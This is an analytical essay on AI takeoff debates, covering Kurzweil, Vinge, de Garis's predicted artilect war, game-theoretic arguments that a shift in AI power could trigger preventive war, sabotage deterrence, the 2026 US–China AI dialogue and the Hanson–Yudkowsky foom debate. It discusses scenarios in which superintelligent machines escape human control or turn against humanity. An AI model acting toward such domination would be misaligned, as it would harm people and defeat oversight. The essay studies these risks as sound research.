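Kurzweil can reply that his curve has included this feedback all along, because engineers have long used each generation of computers to design the next. He set out the idea mathematically in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge about building computers, V the computing power a given sum buys, and a and b constants:

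V = aW

dW/dt = bV

In Kurzweil's model, more knowledge makes better computers, and better computers produce knowledge faster, so both grow exponentially. He adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong if he thought the model had no feedback.

Kurzweil acknowledges, however, that the feedback is weak. His first equation makes each discovery add a fixed amount to computing power, which he calls conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects, as a better circuit and a better algorithm do. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried the stronger assumption that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge. He found that if a constant number of unassisted people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power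 follows an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, computing power becomes infinite on a definite date. When people and computers both contribute, the curve looks unremarkable until the computers' share catches up, and then it rises sharply.

Moravec thought his assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he kept weakening it. The singularity disappeared only when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge. It remained when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, which would happen if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil avoids this case by making spending on computing grow with time. If he had made it grow with knowledge, his equations would also have produced a singularity.

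Kurzweil knew of such equations but rejected them in the appendix for two reasons. Infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and the historical data fit a double exponential. The first reason rules out only the last stretch of the curve. The second has a deeper problem, because people did the research throughout the period the data cover. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that as long as people think and work at a constant speed, nobody can tell from the record whether computing power grows exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting.

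To gauge how strong the existing feedback is, Yudkowsky proposed imagining Intel's engineers working with ten-year-old computers. He guessed that Moore's law would hardly slow, with a doubling perhaps every nineteen months instead of eighteen. He thought computers six doublings ahead of their time would not help the engineers much either. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, those six doublings would make progress 64 times faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not work at Intel, and one reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. He answered that the company would link many old machines together. Even if the reader was right, needing a computer to design chips is very different from running on one.

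Kurzweil has a better defence, although he does not make it in the appendix. Moore's law has required more and more labour and money because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Suppose that in Solomonoff's model each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the one before. The researchers would work twice as fast on a problem twice as hard, so each doubling would still take 24 months and Moore's law would "remain on course". The remark Yudkowsky found bizarre makes sense on this assumption. But difficulty would have to rise at almost exactly the same rate as speed, and Kurzweil gives no reason to expect that. His historical curve doesn't show whether it will, so settling the question requires measurements of the feedback in AI research itself.

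Kevin Kelly doubted that smarter machines would go on to build still smarter ones. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the essay Kurzweil answered in 2006, he observed that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than itself. People may be in the same position, or greater intelligence may have to evolve slowly. Engineers have since built systems that beat people at many intellectual tasks, so the chimp comparison now seems less apt. A clever machine might still lack one ability it needs to build a cleverer one.

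### Hall's objection to the route

Unlike Yudkowsky, who criticized Kurzweil's pace, J. Storrs Hall criticized his route to AI in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006). Hall thought Kurzweil's forecasts were about as good as anyone could make, but too conservative on one point. Hall expected engineers to build AI well before nanotechnology allowed them to scan a brain neuron by neuron. The hardware already existed, though it was expensive, and he thought the breakthroughs that would let programs learn for themselves "could happen easily in the next decade".

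The order mattered to Hall because Kurzweil's hope for a good outcome depended on it. If engineers modelled machine minds on human brains, the machines would have human morals and values built in. Hall agreed that this would be wise, but he feared a shortcut that lacked this safeguard. Corporations already relied on decision-support systems whose algorithms no manager understood. He wrote that it was a short step from there to a system that made better decisions than the managers did, at least for the corporation's profits.

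Hall was right about the order, since language models came first and their makers did not need to scan anyone's brain. He was only partly right about values. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including writing about right and wrong, and companies then train them further to behave well. This gives them much more exposure to human values than a profit-maximizing program would have. But a system can describe human values accurately without acting on them, so the engineers' route does not automatically protect us. Kurzweil's route might not have protected us either, since a faithful copy of a human brain would presumably include the capacity for cruelty.

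The merger that Kurzweil relied on has barely begun. BCI Intel (2026), a website that tracks brain–computer interfaces, counted about 100 people with such implants in the cortex as of March 2026, all in research programmes. Of these, 21 were in the trial run by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) gave a higher figure for the company in June, but its evidence was a social media post.

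These implants help people move or communicate. In Britain, seven patients had surgery between October and December 2025 for a study of whether Neuralink's device is safe and works. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* gives its aim as greater independence for paralysed people. The Debrief reported that Neuralink's first recipient, who is quadriplegic, has used his implant to play video games and learn Japanese. Many more people, over 200,000 according to BCI Intel, have deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease, tremor and epilepsy. All these devices treat illness or restore lost abilities, and none makes its user more intelligent in the way Kurzweil has in mind.

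Musk announced "high-volume production" of Neuralink implants for 2026. The head of a competing company, quoted in The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* (2026), took this to mean hundreds a year, moving toward the low thousands. At two thousand a year, about twenty thousand people would have an implant by the mid-2030s.

The delay affects Kurzweil's claim about speed as well as his claim about safety. In the 2002 chat, Vinge repeated Moravec's observation that someone whose own intellect keeps improving along with the technology sees no singularity, whereas the change could be "pretty unknowable" to someone with only human intellect. Kurzweil agreed. He said that people would have to merge with the technology to avoid being "crushed" by it, and he wrote in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* that growth would look like a rupture in history to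 unenhanced humans. So even on Kurzweil's account, the transition will be abrupt for nearly everyone if machines become superhuman while almost nobody has merged with them.

Kurzweil said that superintelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to the people left behind, meeting all their needs with a trivial part of their capacity. The chat's host, the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois, asked why the superintelligences should bother. Kurzweil replied that for a while, at least, they would want to preserve this knowledge, as people today value things from the past. This is a weak guarantee, since people value the past but still demolish many old buildings.

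### Vinge's attempt to aim for a soft takeoff

Vinge expected the feedback that Yudkowsky found missing in Kurzweil. His 1993 essay, reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and in the chat he thought it possible that second and third generations would follow in a matter of weeks. He did not want this to happen. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called a takeoff that lasts days or hours "tailor made for nightmares", a fear he based on an analogy with how people treat animals. He thought that a transition lasting years might allow time to plan and "time to create good feeling with the new entities".

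In the slides he presented that September, Vinge listed a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), an innocent experiment and an arms race as possible triggers for a hard takeoff. Nobody chooses the outcome in any of these cases. He seems to have feared the arms race most. When Yudkowsky asked in the chat for advice to the first team, Vinge said he had no surefire safety advice, but he bet that arms races against the clock would be the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

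Vinge thought that banning research was futile, so he looked for a kind of research that people could encourage. He favored intelligence amplification because thousands of researchers already worked on it, many without thinking about the singularity. It might help those researchers keep up with events and, combined with the internet, let very large numbers of thoughtful people work on the problem. He still objected to suppressing research in a 2008 interview, published as Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he warned that suppression might drive development into less controllable places.

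The proposal has partly come true, through software rather than changes to the brain. A programmer who works with a language model is amplified in roughly Vinge's sense, since he expected amplification to come from better interfaces between people and computers. But the model that helps the programmer may later do the job alone, so encouraging amplification also encourages the separate machine minds that Vinge hoped people could keep up with. If the programmer works on AI, amplification also strengthens the feedback loop. Vinge had conceded that amplification might not slow the transition, and it could well speed it up.

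Mike Gannis objected that amplified humans would bring their evolved aggression with them, a problem that applies however well the technology works. He said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed, except about Gannis being that person. In the 2002 chat, when Dozois hoped that the first superintelligences would be enhanced humans, Vinge had likewise answered that he was not sure whom to trust as the first "god like" human.

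Vinge argued that governments and others should strongly encourage public research on amplification, since nobody can ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any single person. Both remedies make it less likely that one amplified person or army will dominate everyone else. But they do nothing about the aggression itself, and they would spread the new powers among many groups that already have reasons to fight.

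## De Garis's predicted war and the objection from conflict

Vinge feared that an arms race might set off a hard takeoff. Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts instead that machines will improve gradually, people will see where this is leading, and they will go to war over it before superintelligence exists. De Garis wrote the paper while directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, and he said he was highly ambivalent about the machines his field was trying to build. He had worried about the politics of such machines since at least 1989, when he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990).

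De Garis calls the machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He estimates that a brain processes about 10^16 bits a second and that a handheld device storing one bit on every atom could process 10^40, a trillion trillion times as many. These figures describe raw switching speed, and he concedes that engineers would still have to learn from neuroscience how to make such hardware intelligent. He expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but no handheld device came close. The failed forecast does little to weaken his political argument, which requires only that machines clearly outclass people.

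### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expects humanity to split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. He expects industry and the armed forces to back them, since neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. Terrans want to stop the Cosmists because an artilect might come to regard people as pests and could easily wipe them out. Cyborgs, whom Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

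De Garis disagrees with those Cyborgs who think their route would avoid the conflict because everyone could become an artilect. He expects Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, since machinery would do nearly all the thinking in both. He also expects Terrans to grow more alarmed as Cyborgs become more common in daily life. If he is right, the merger that Kurzweil offers as protection would bring the war closer.

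In de Garis's scenario, the war grows out of the ordinary trade in household robots, which get smarter every year. Political parties form over whether to keep developing them, and then people start to murder the heads of robotics companies and burn down factories. The Terrans know they must act before artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, because ordinary humans will lose any fight against them. They plan to seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs to save billions of people. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, so the purge turns into a war.

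De Garis's predicted war depends on a fairly soft takeoff. If machines went from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, the Terrans would have no time to form a political party or raise an army. A soft takeoff is attractive because it gives people more time, but they could also use that time to organise a war.

De Garis's evidence for the split is weak. He asks audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually divide between 60–40 and 40–60. But voting no at a lecture doesn't show that someone is willing to kill over the question. The camps would also cut across every country, and the Terrans at least would have to build an army from nothing. The Cosmists would die along with everyone else if artilects turned on humanity, so part of the disagreement is about how large the risk is. Evidence can narrow that disagreement,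 and a frightening accident might turn many Cosmists into Terrans without any fighting.

### How de Garis gets to billions of deaths

De Garis's casualty figure is an extrapolation from past wars and does not depend on the quarrel between the camps. He plots one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the curve to the late twenty-first century.

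The result is easy to reproduce. If we place the Napoleonic Wars at 1810, the Second World War at 1943 and the artilect war at 2080, an exponential curve through the first two predicts between 2.8 and 11.5 billion deaths in the third. The upper figure exceeds the present population of the world. A straight line through the same two points gives only 100 to 200 million. The estimate also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and including it would make the rise look much less steady. De Garis's other totals are also imprecise. He puts political deaths in the twentieth century at about 300 million in this paper and at about 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*.

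A war with modern weapons could kill an enormous number of people, but the graph gives no reason to expect billions of deaths in particular. The argument that people would fight does not depend on that figure, and a war that killed a thousandth as many would still rule out a soft landing.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's answers

De Garis's Terrans turn to violence because they see no peaceful way to stop the machines. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed one. His unease began when he met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology pose a danger that nuclear weapons do not, because their products may be able to copy themselves. He also argued that a small group might manage these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials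 and large industrial effort needed to build a bomb.

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research and to let inspectors verify that they had done so. One of his models was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The precedent is mixed because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme for about two decades.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies are inevitable and are best managed through ethical guidelines and oversight. He also objected that broad relinquishment would drive research underground. In his 2005 book, he argues that opposition to human enhancement would fail because people want longer, healthier lives too much to refuse them, and that the benefits would spread widely because new technologies start out expensive and soon become cheap.

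The claims that a ban would fail and that opposition would lose work as replies to de Garis only if the losers accept defeat. He expects the Terrans to strike early because he also thinks they will lose if they wait. If Kurzweil persuades them that no ban can work, they lose one of their main reasons to stick to politics.

The spread of benefits is a better answer, since people with a stake in a technology have less reason to fight it, and it would probably make the Terran camp much smaller. History also gives Kurzweil's view some support. Soldiers and courts defeated the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and most opponents of later technologies never took up arms. But the Luddites feared for their wages, and a cheap robot in every home would not reassure someone whose fear is that robots will eventually kill everyone.

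### Why the side that is losing power may strike first

De Garis once imagined a less violent ending. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises a magazine interview in which he had the Cosmists escape into space and leave the Terrans in charge of the Earth. This bargain would be sensible if the Terrans could trust the artilects never to return, but they would have no way to enforce it against far more powerful beings.

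The political scientist James Fearon gave a general account of this difficulty in 1995. War harms both sides, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. But if power is shifting, the rising side will be able to demand more later, and nothing forces it to keep a promise not to. The declining side may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither side hates the other or miscalculates.

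Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years, or 100 points in all. If they fight now, the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to the declining state and 40 − 10 = 30 to its rival. Both would do better with a lasting deal that gave the declining state 55 points and its rival 45.

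Now suppose the rival's AI programme will cut the declining state's chance of victory to 20 per cent within a year. With 90 points left by then, the declining state could expect only 18 − 10 = 8 from a war, so the rival will have no reason to leave it more than 8. Even if the rival hands over all 10 points in the first year, the declining state ends up with only 18, so it does better to attack now, although both sides would have preferred the 55–45 deal.

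### Whether a slower shift helps

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that the commitment problem depends on how far power shifts between rounds of bargaining. In the example, spreading the same fall from 60 to 20 per cent evenly over more years makes waiting more attractive to the declining state.

| Time the shift takes | Chance of winning after one year | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting a year |
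|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 50 | 18 |
| 5 years | 52% | 50 | 46.8 |
| 10 years | 56% | 50 | 50.4 |

The last column is the value of fighting a year later plus the 10 points the rival can concede in the first year. A shift in power over five years still leads to war, while over ten years the rival can concede enough each year to keep the peace. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but a takeoff can be soft and still shift power too fast for this kind of bargaining.

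A smooth trend keeps the peace only if governments also believe that it will stay smooth. In the ten-year case, waiting is better by only 0.4 points, so the declining state will attack if it thinks there is slightly more than a 1 per cent chance that the rest of the shift will come all at once in the next year.

A slower shift weakens the motive for a deliberate attack, but it also prolongs the rivalry, which leaves more time for a war to start by mistake. If each year brings a 3 per cent chance of war through accident or misjudgement, the risk over ten years is about 26 per cent. If the takeoff lasts only a few days, rivals might not notice until it is over. The temptation to attack may be greatest when the shift takes between several months and a few years, which is long enough for a rival to see it coming but too short for the two sides to reach an agreement.

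The damage from war can matter even more than the speed of the shift. If each side lost 50 points by fighting instead of 10, the declining state would gain nothing by attacking, even if the shift took only a year. Nuclear war would do at least that much damage, which is probably the best reason to doubt that China and the United States would fight over AI. This reason would be weaker if AI helped one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. It also does not apply to people who expect extinction, as de Garis's Terrans do, because they would accept almost any losses to prevent it and no yearly payment would compensate them.

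### Whether one actor can still pull ahead

This kind of commitment problem arises only if AI can greatly shift the balance of power. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, which might be expected to prevent this by giving competitors time to copy each other. He considered a transition that resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times faster.

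Kokotajlo began with the claim that since the Industrial Revolution a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. He noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of just under four months should be. Leads of this length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries, since a single company leaks less than a whole economy. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

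Kokotajlo himself gave the best reply in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has hoarded 300 ideas and its competitors find 100 a year, which puts it three years ahead. If the competitors speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. He compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway with a strong wind behind both. If the wind supplies most of the acceleration, the gap grows slightly in metres but shrinks dramatically in seconds.

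This is a serious objection, but it works only if the leader gets most of its new ideas from public research. If every project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, and that lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano objected that a company that hoards its inventions will fall behind competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the money, but he agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily. That concession matters most here because states already have armies and can tax a whole economy to fund a secret project.

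Even a mistaken belief that a rival may be months away from such an advantage is enough to start a war, and a government would have only incomplete intelligence about work inside data centres to judge by.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that could halt its rival's AI programme from a distance would have an alternative to preventive war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers may soon have this ability. They call the resulting situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each state would have little reason to make a bid for superintelligence, because it would expect rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. They deny advocating attacks and present MAIM as a dynamic that existing vulnerabilities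 make possible and that governments could learn to keep stable.

Unlike Kurzweil's argument about defences, *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses the commitment problem directly, because its proposal does not require anyone to trust a promise. In the numerical example, the declining state could keep its chance of victory near 60 per cent by disrupting the rival's programme, so it would have no reason to attack early.

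*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but raises two objections. Sabotage could escalate into military conflict. And if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, the only remaining threat will be a missile strike, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable. The second problem is especially hard to avoid because developers have good reasons to improve their security anyway, if only to keep criminals from stealing their models.

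*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability also requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it. The paper lists precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied operations against Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these was a case of mutual deterrence, because in each the target kept working on the technology despite the danger of sabotage, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The precedents show that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but not that the threat of sabotage alone would make a rival give one up.

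Gradual progress makes the threat harder to use. A company that trains a slightly stronger model every few months never crosses an obvious line. A rival country may therefore wait too long, or attack a project that nobody intended as a bid for superintelligence.

### The US–China dialogue

So far, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have talked as well as competed. In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, and Beijing calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. They planned the next exchange for November.

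Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the September results may be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

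Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that they would advance the dialogue there to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Afterwards, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions promises of further cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. None of these reports describes a working channel. The two leaders expect to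 meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Both measures could reduce the risk of accidental war, which grows the longer the rivalry lasts. The rule about military decisions is weaker than it sounds, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still technically taking part in the decision. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* observes that people have already lost control if they hold it in name but cannot exercise it.

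Neither measure deals with the shift in power. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he said the two countries could build safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted from CBS News in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If both governments believe that, both have a strong reason to fear coming second.

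Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since made a more ambitious proposal in "AI 2040", a policy roadmap that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In it, the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race against what it suspects the other is doing. Openness would reduce the fear of a sudden jump, and in the example that fear is enough to start a war even when the shift takes ten years. But the leader would probably lose much of its lead, and a government that expects the winner to take everything will be reluctant to accept that.

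## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks over whether the winner of such a race could take everything. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their alternating posts from a blog they shared. "Foom" is their word for sudden, runaway growth in one system's abilities. Both men expected machine intelligence to make the world change much faster. Yudkowsky thought the speed-up could happen inside a single project, while Hanson expected it to spread across the whole economy.

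### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky treats both intelligence and natural selection as searches through a vast number of possible designs for the few that work. He distinguishes the search process from the designs it finds. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, but they did almost nothing to improve natural selection. The rare exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, began new epochs in the history of life. Human brains search much faster than evolution does, and their inventions have accumulated, yet today's inventors have essentially the same brains as the first farmers.

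An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because it could produce a better searcher. Yudkowsky predicted that its progress would be either flat or explosive. Below some threshold, the AI would achieve little, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, while above it Good's intelligence explosion would begin.

He considered the objection that each equal step might take exponentially more work. He replied that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and the path to human brains doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This evidence is thin because it comes from one lineage and nobody can measure whether the steps from ape to human were equal.

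Yudkowsky also expects a single winner because of the comparison with brains. Humans did not trade improvements with other animals before dominating them. The first self-copying molecule had no trading partners either, since nothing else on the planet was evolving. Hanson granted that humans had gained something important over chimpanzees, but he thought it was a one-time gain that let people accumulate knowledge by passing it on. If so, the human advantage came largely from sharing, which makes humans a poor model for a machine that improves alone.

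### Engelbart's team and the small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that develops tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones secret until it can enter and dominate most industries at once. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. They were working with one of the century's most powerful inventions and saw where it was going years before almost anyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also depend on thousands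 of small insights that accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

The comparison astonished Yudkowsky. He thought the loop was weak because Engelbart's tools, like the computers at Intel, left the engineers' brains unchanged.

Hanson listed factors that help a leader pull away from its competitors, such as designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, or victories that make the next one easier. He also listed factors that narrow the gap, such as competitors copying each other, sharing standards or depending on one another for parts. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

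They also disagreed about method. Hanson relied on what economists had learned about innovation and complained that Yudkowsky was using a new, untested theory. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the economic record resembles a machine that rewrites itself, so one has to reason from causes. Both complaints are fair, because Hanson's method will miss anything truly new and Yudkowsky's gives him few chances to discover a mistake before takeoff.

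### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson bases his positive case on the history of economic growth. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides the human past into eras, each with a nearly constant doubling time. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each switch to a faster era took less time than one doubling in the previous era. Fire, writing and computers did not cause such a switch.

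He had fitted the pattern more formally in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), using 54 estimates of world output. One version of the model adds exponential curves together. The other blends the old mode of growth, x, with the new one, y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a equals 1, this is ordinary addition. Higher values of a make the switch more abrupt, and values close to zero make it very gradual. The best fit gives 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it.

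| Era | Doubling time in the 2008 article | 2000 paper, simple sum | 2000 paper, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era | A week to a month | About 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that growth will speed up by about as much as it did before. The two versions of the model fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but their forecasts differ widely. The simple sum needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and this awkward addition produces the estimates of one year and four years. Hanson prefers the blended version, but in the abstract of a later draft he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within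 a century (Hanson, December 2000).

The figures in the 2008 article are slightly inconsistent. Hanson says that earlier switches made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that another would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range is much closer to the result of dividing the blended model's 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors. The correction makes little practical difference, since an economy that doubles every three months still grows sixteenfold in a year.

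In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected to the choice of comparison as "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past events that support its own forecast. Hanson compares advanced AI to the rise of farming and industry, while someone else had compared belief in the singularity to prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky thought the origin of life was the only event on the right scale. Hanson's two or three past transitions are a tiny sample, but Yudkowsky has no past cases of self-rewriting machines.

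### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson expected the gains from the next switch to be spread fairly widely. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he observed that first movers seem to have gained less with each era and suggested three reasons. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so a leading group has less time to outbreed the rest. People can copy a new idea without being displaced by its inventors. Economies have also come to depend more on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on everyone else. Hanson concluded that the next era would bring "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

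One reader objected that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. The objection is good because two of Hanson's three reasons depend on rivals being able to learn from the leader or trade with it.

Even if Hanson is right about who benefits, the transition he describes is extremely fast. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from trend, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. It would last long enough to count as a soft takeoff, but most of the change would come at the end. Once output was doubling every month, a law that took eighteen months to pass would take effect in an economy about 260,000 times larger than the one it was written for.

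Hanson's mechanism doesn't require superintelligence, only machines that can do most mental work about as well as people. Factories can make such workers much faster than parents and schools can raise and educate human ones. Their cost falls with the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. The computer industry also improves its products more quickly as it grows. Hanson thought the most likely way to get such machines within a century was to scan human brains and run the copies as software.

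Hanson was fairly relaxed about how people would fare. Their wages might fall too low to live on, but owners of land and businesses would become extremely rich, and he thought a small part of that wealth could keep everyone comfortable. He also expected machines to live peacefully among people if they were well integrated into the economy, as short people live among tall ones. But someone who owned nothing would depend on other people's generosity or on a government that could still tax and redistribute. Hanson also predicted that fast machine minds would push slow human committees and regulators to the margins, so people could lose control even if no single project won.

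A single winner also doesn't have to be a disaster. When Hanson linked "friendliness" to the risk that one competitor would dominate all others, Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe a system's goals and behaviour. By his definition, a mind far more powerful than any rival could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about.

### What each man saw in AlphaGo Zero

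The argument resumed in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two into a single network, learned without human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program's success as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design, but DeepMind discarded centuries of Go expertise and got a stronger player. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on specialized parts from many companies, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing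 human players, without the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had emphasized in 2008. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson replied that Go was too narrow to settle the matter. He wanted to know how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Simple software tools had long beaten people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. He thought a human-level AI would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than a firm's. One clever invention can transform a firm, but nations grow more smoothly because they pool the work of thousands of teams. He challenged his critics to collect data on software projects and show that some kind of AI advanced in unusually large and general jumps.

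Hanson was right that one game could show only a little. Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs and always determine who won, but running a business offers nothing comparable. Still, he conceded very little in response to a result that had surprised almost everyone. One reader who leaned towards his side said that a long run of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex would change his mind.

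### How the predictions have fared

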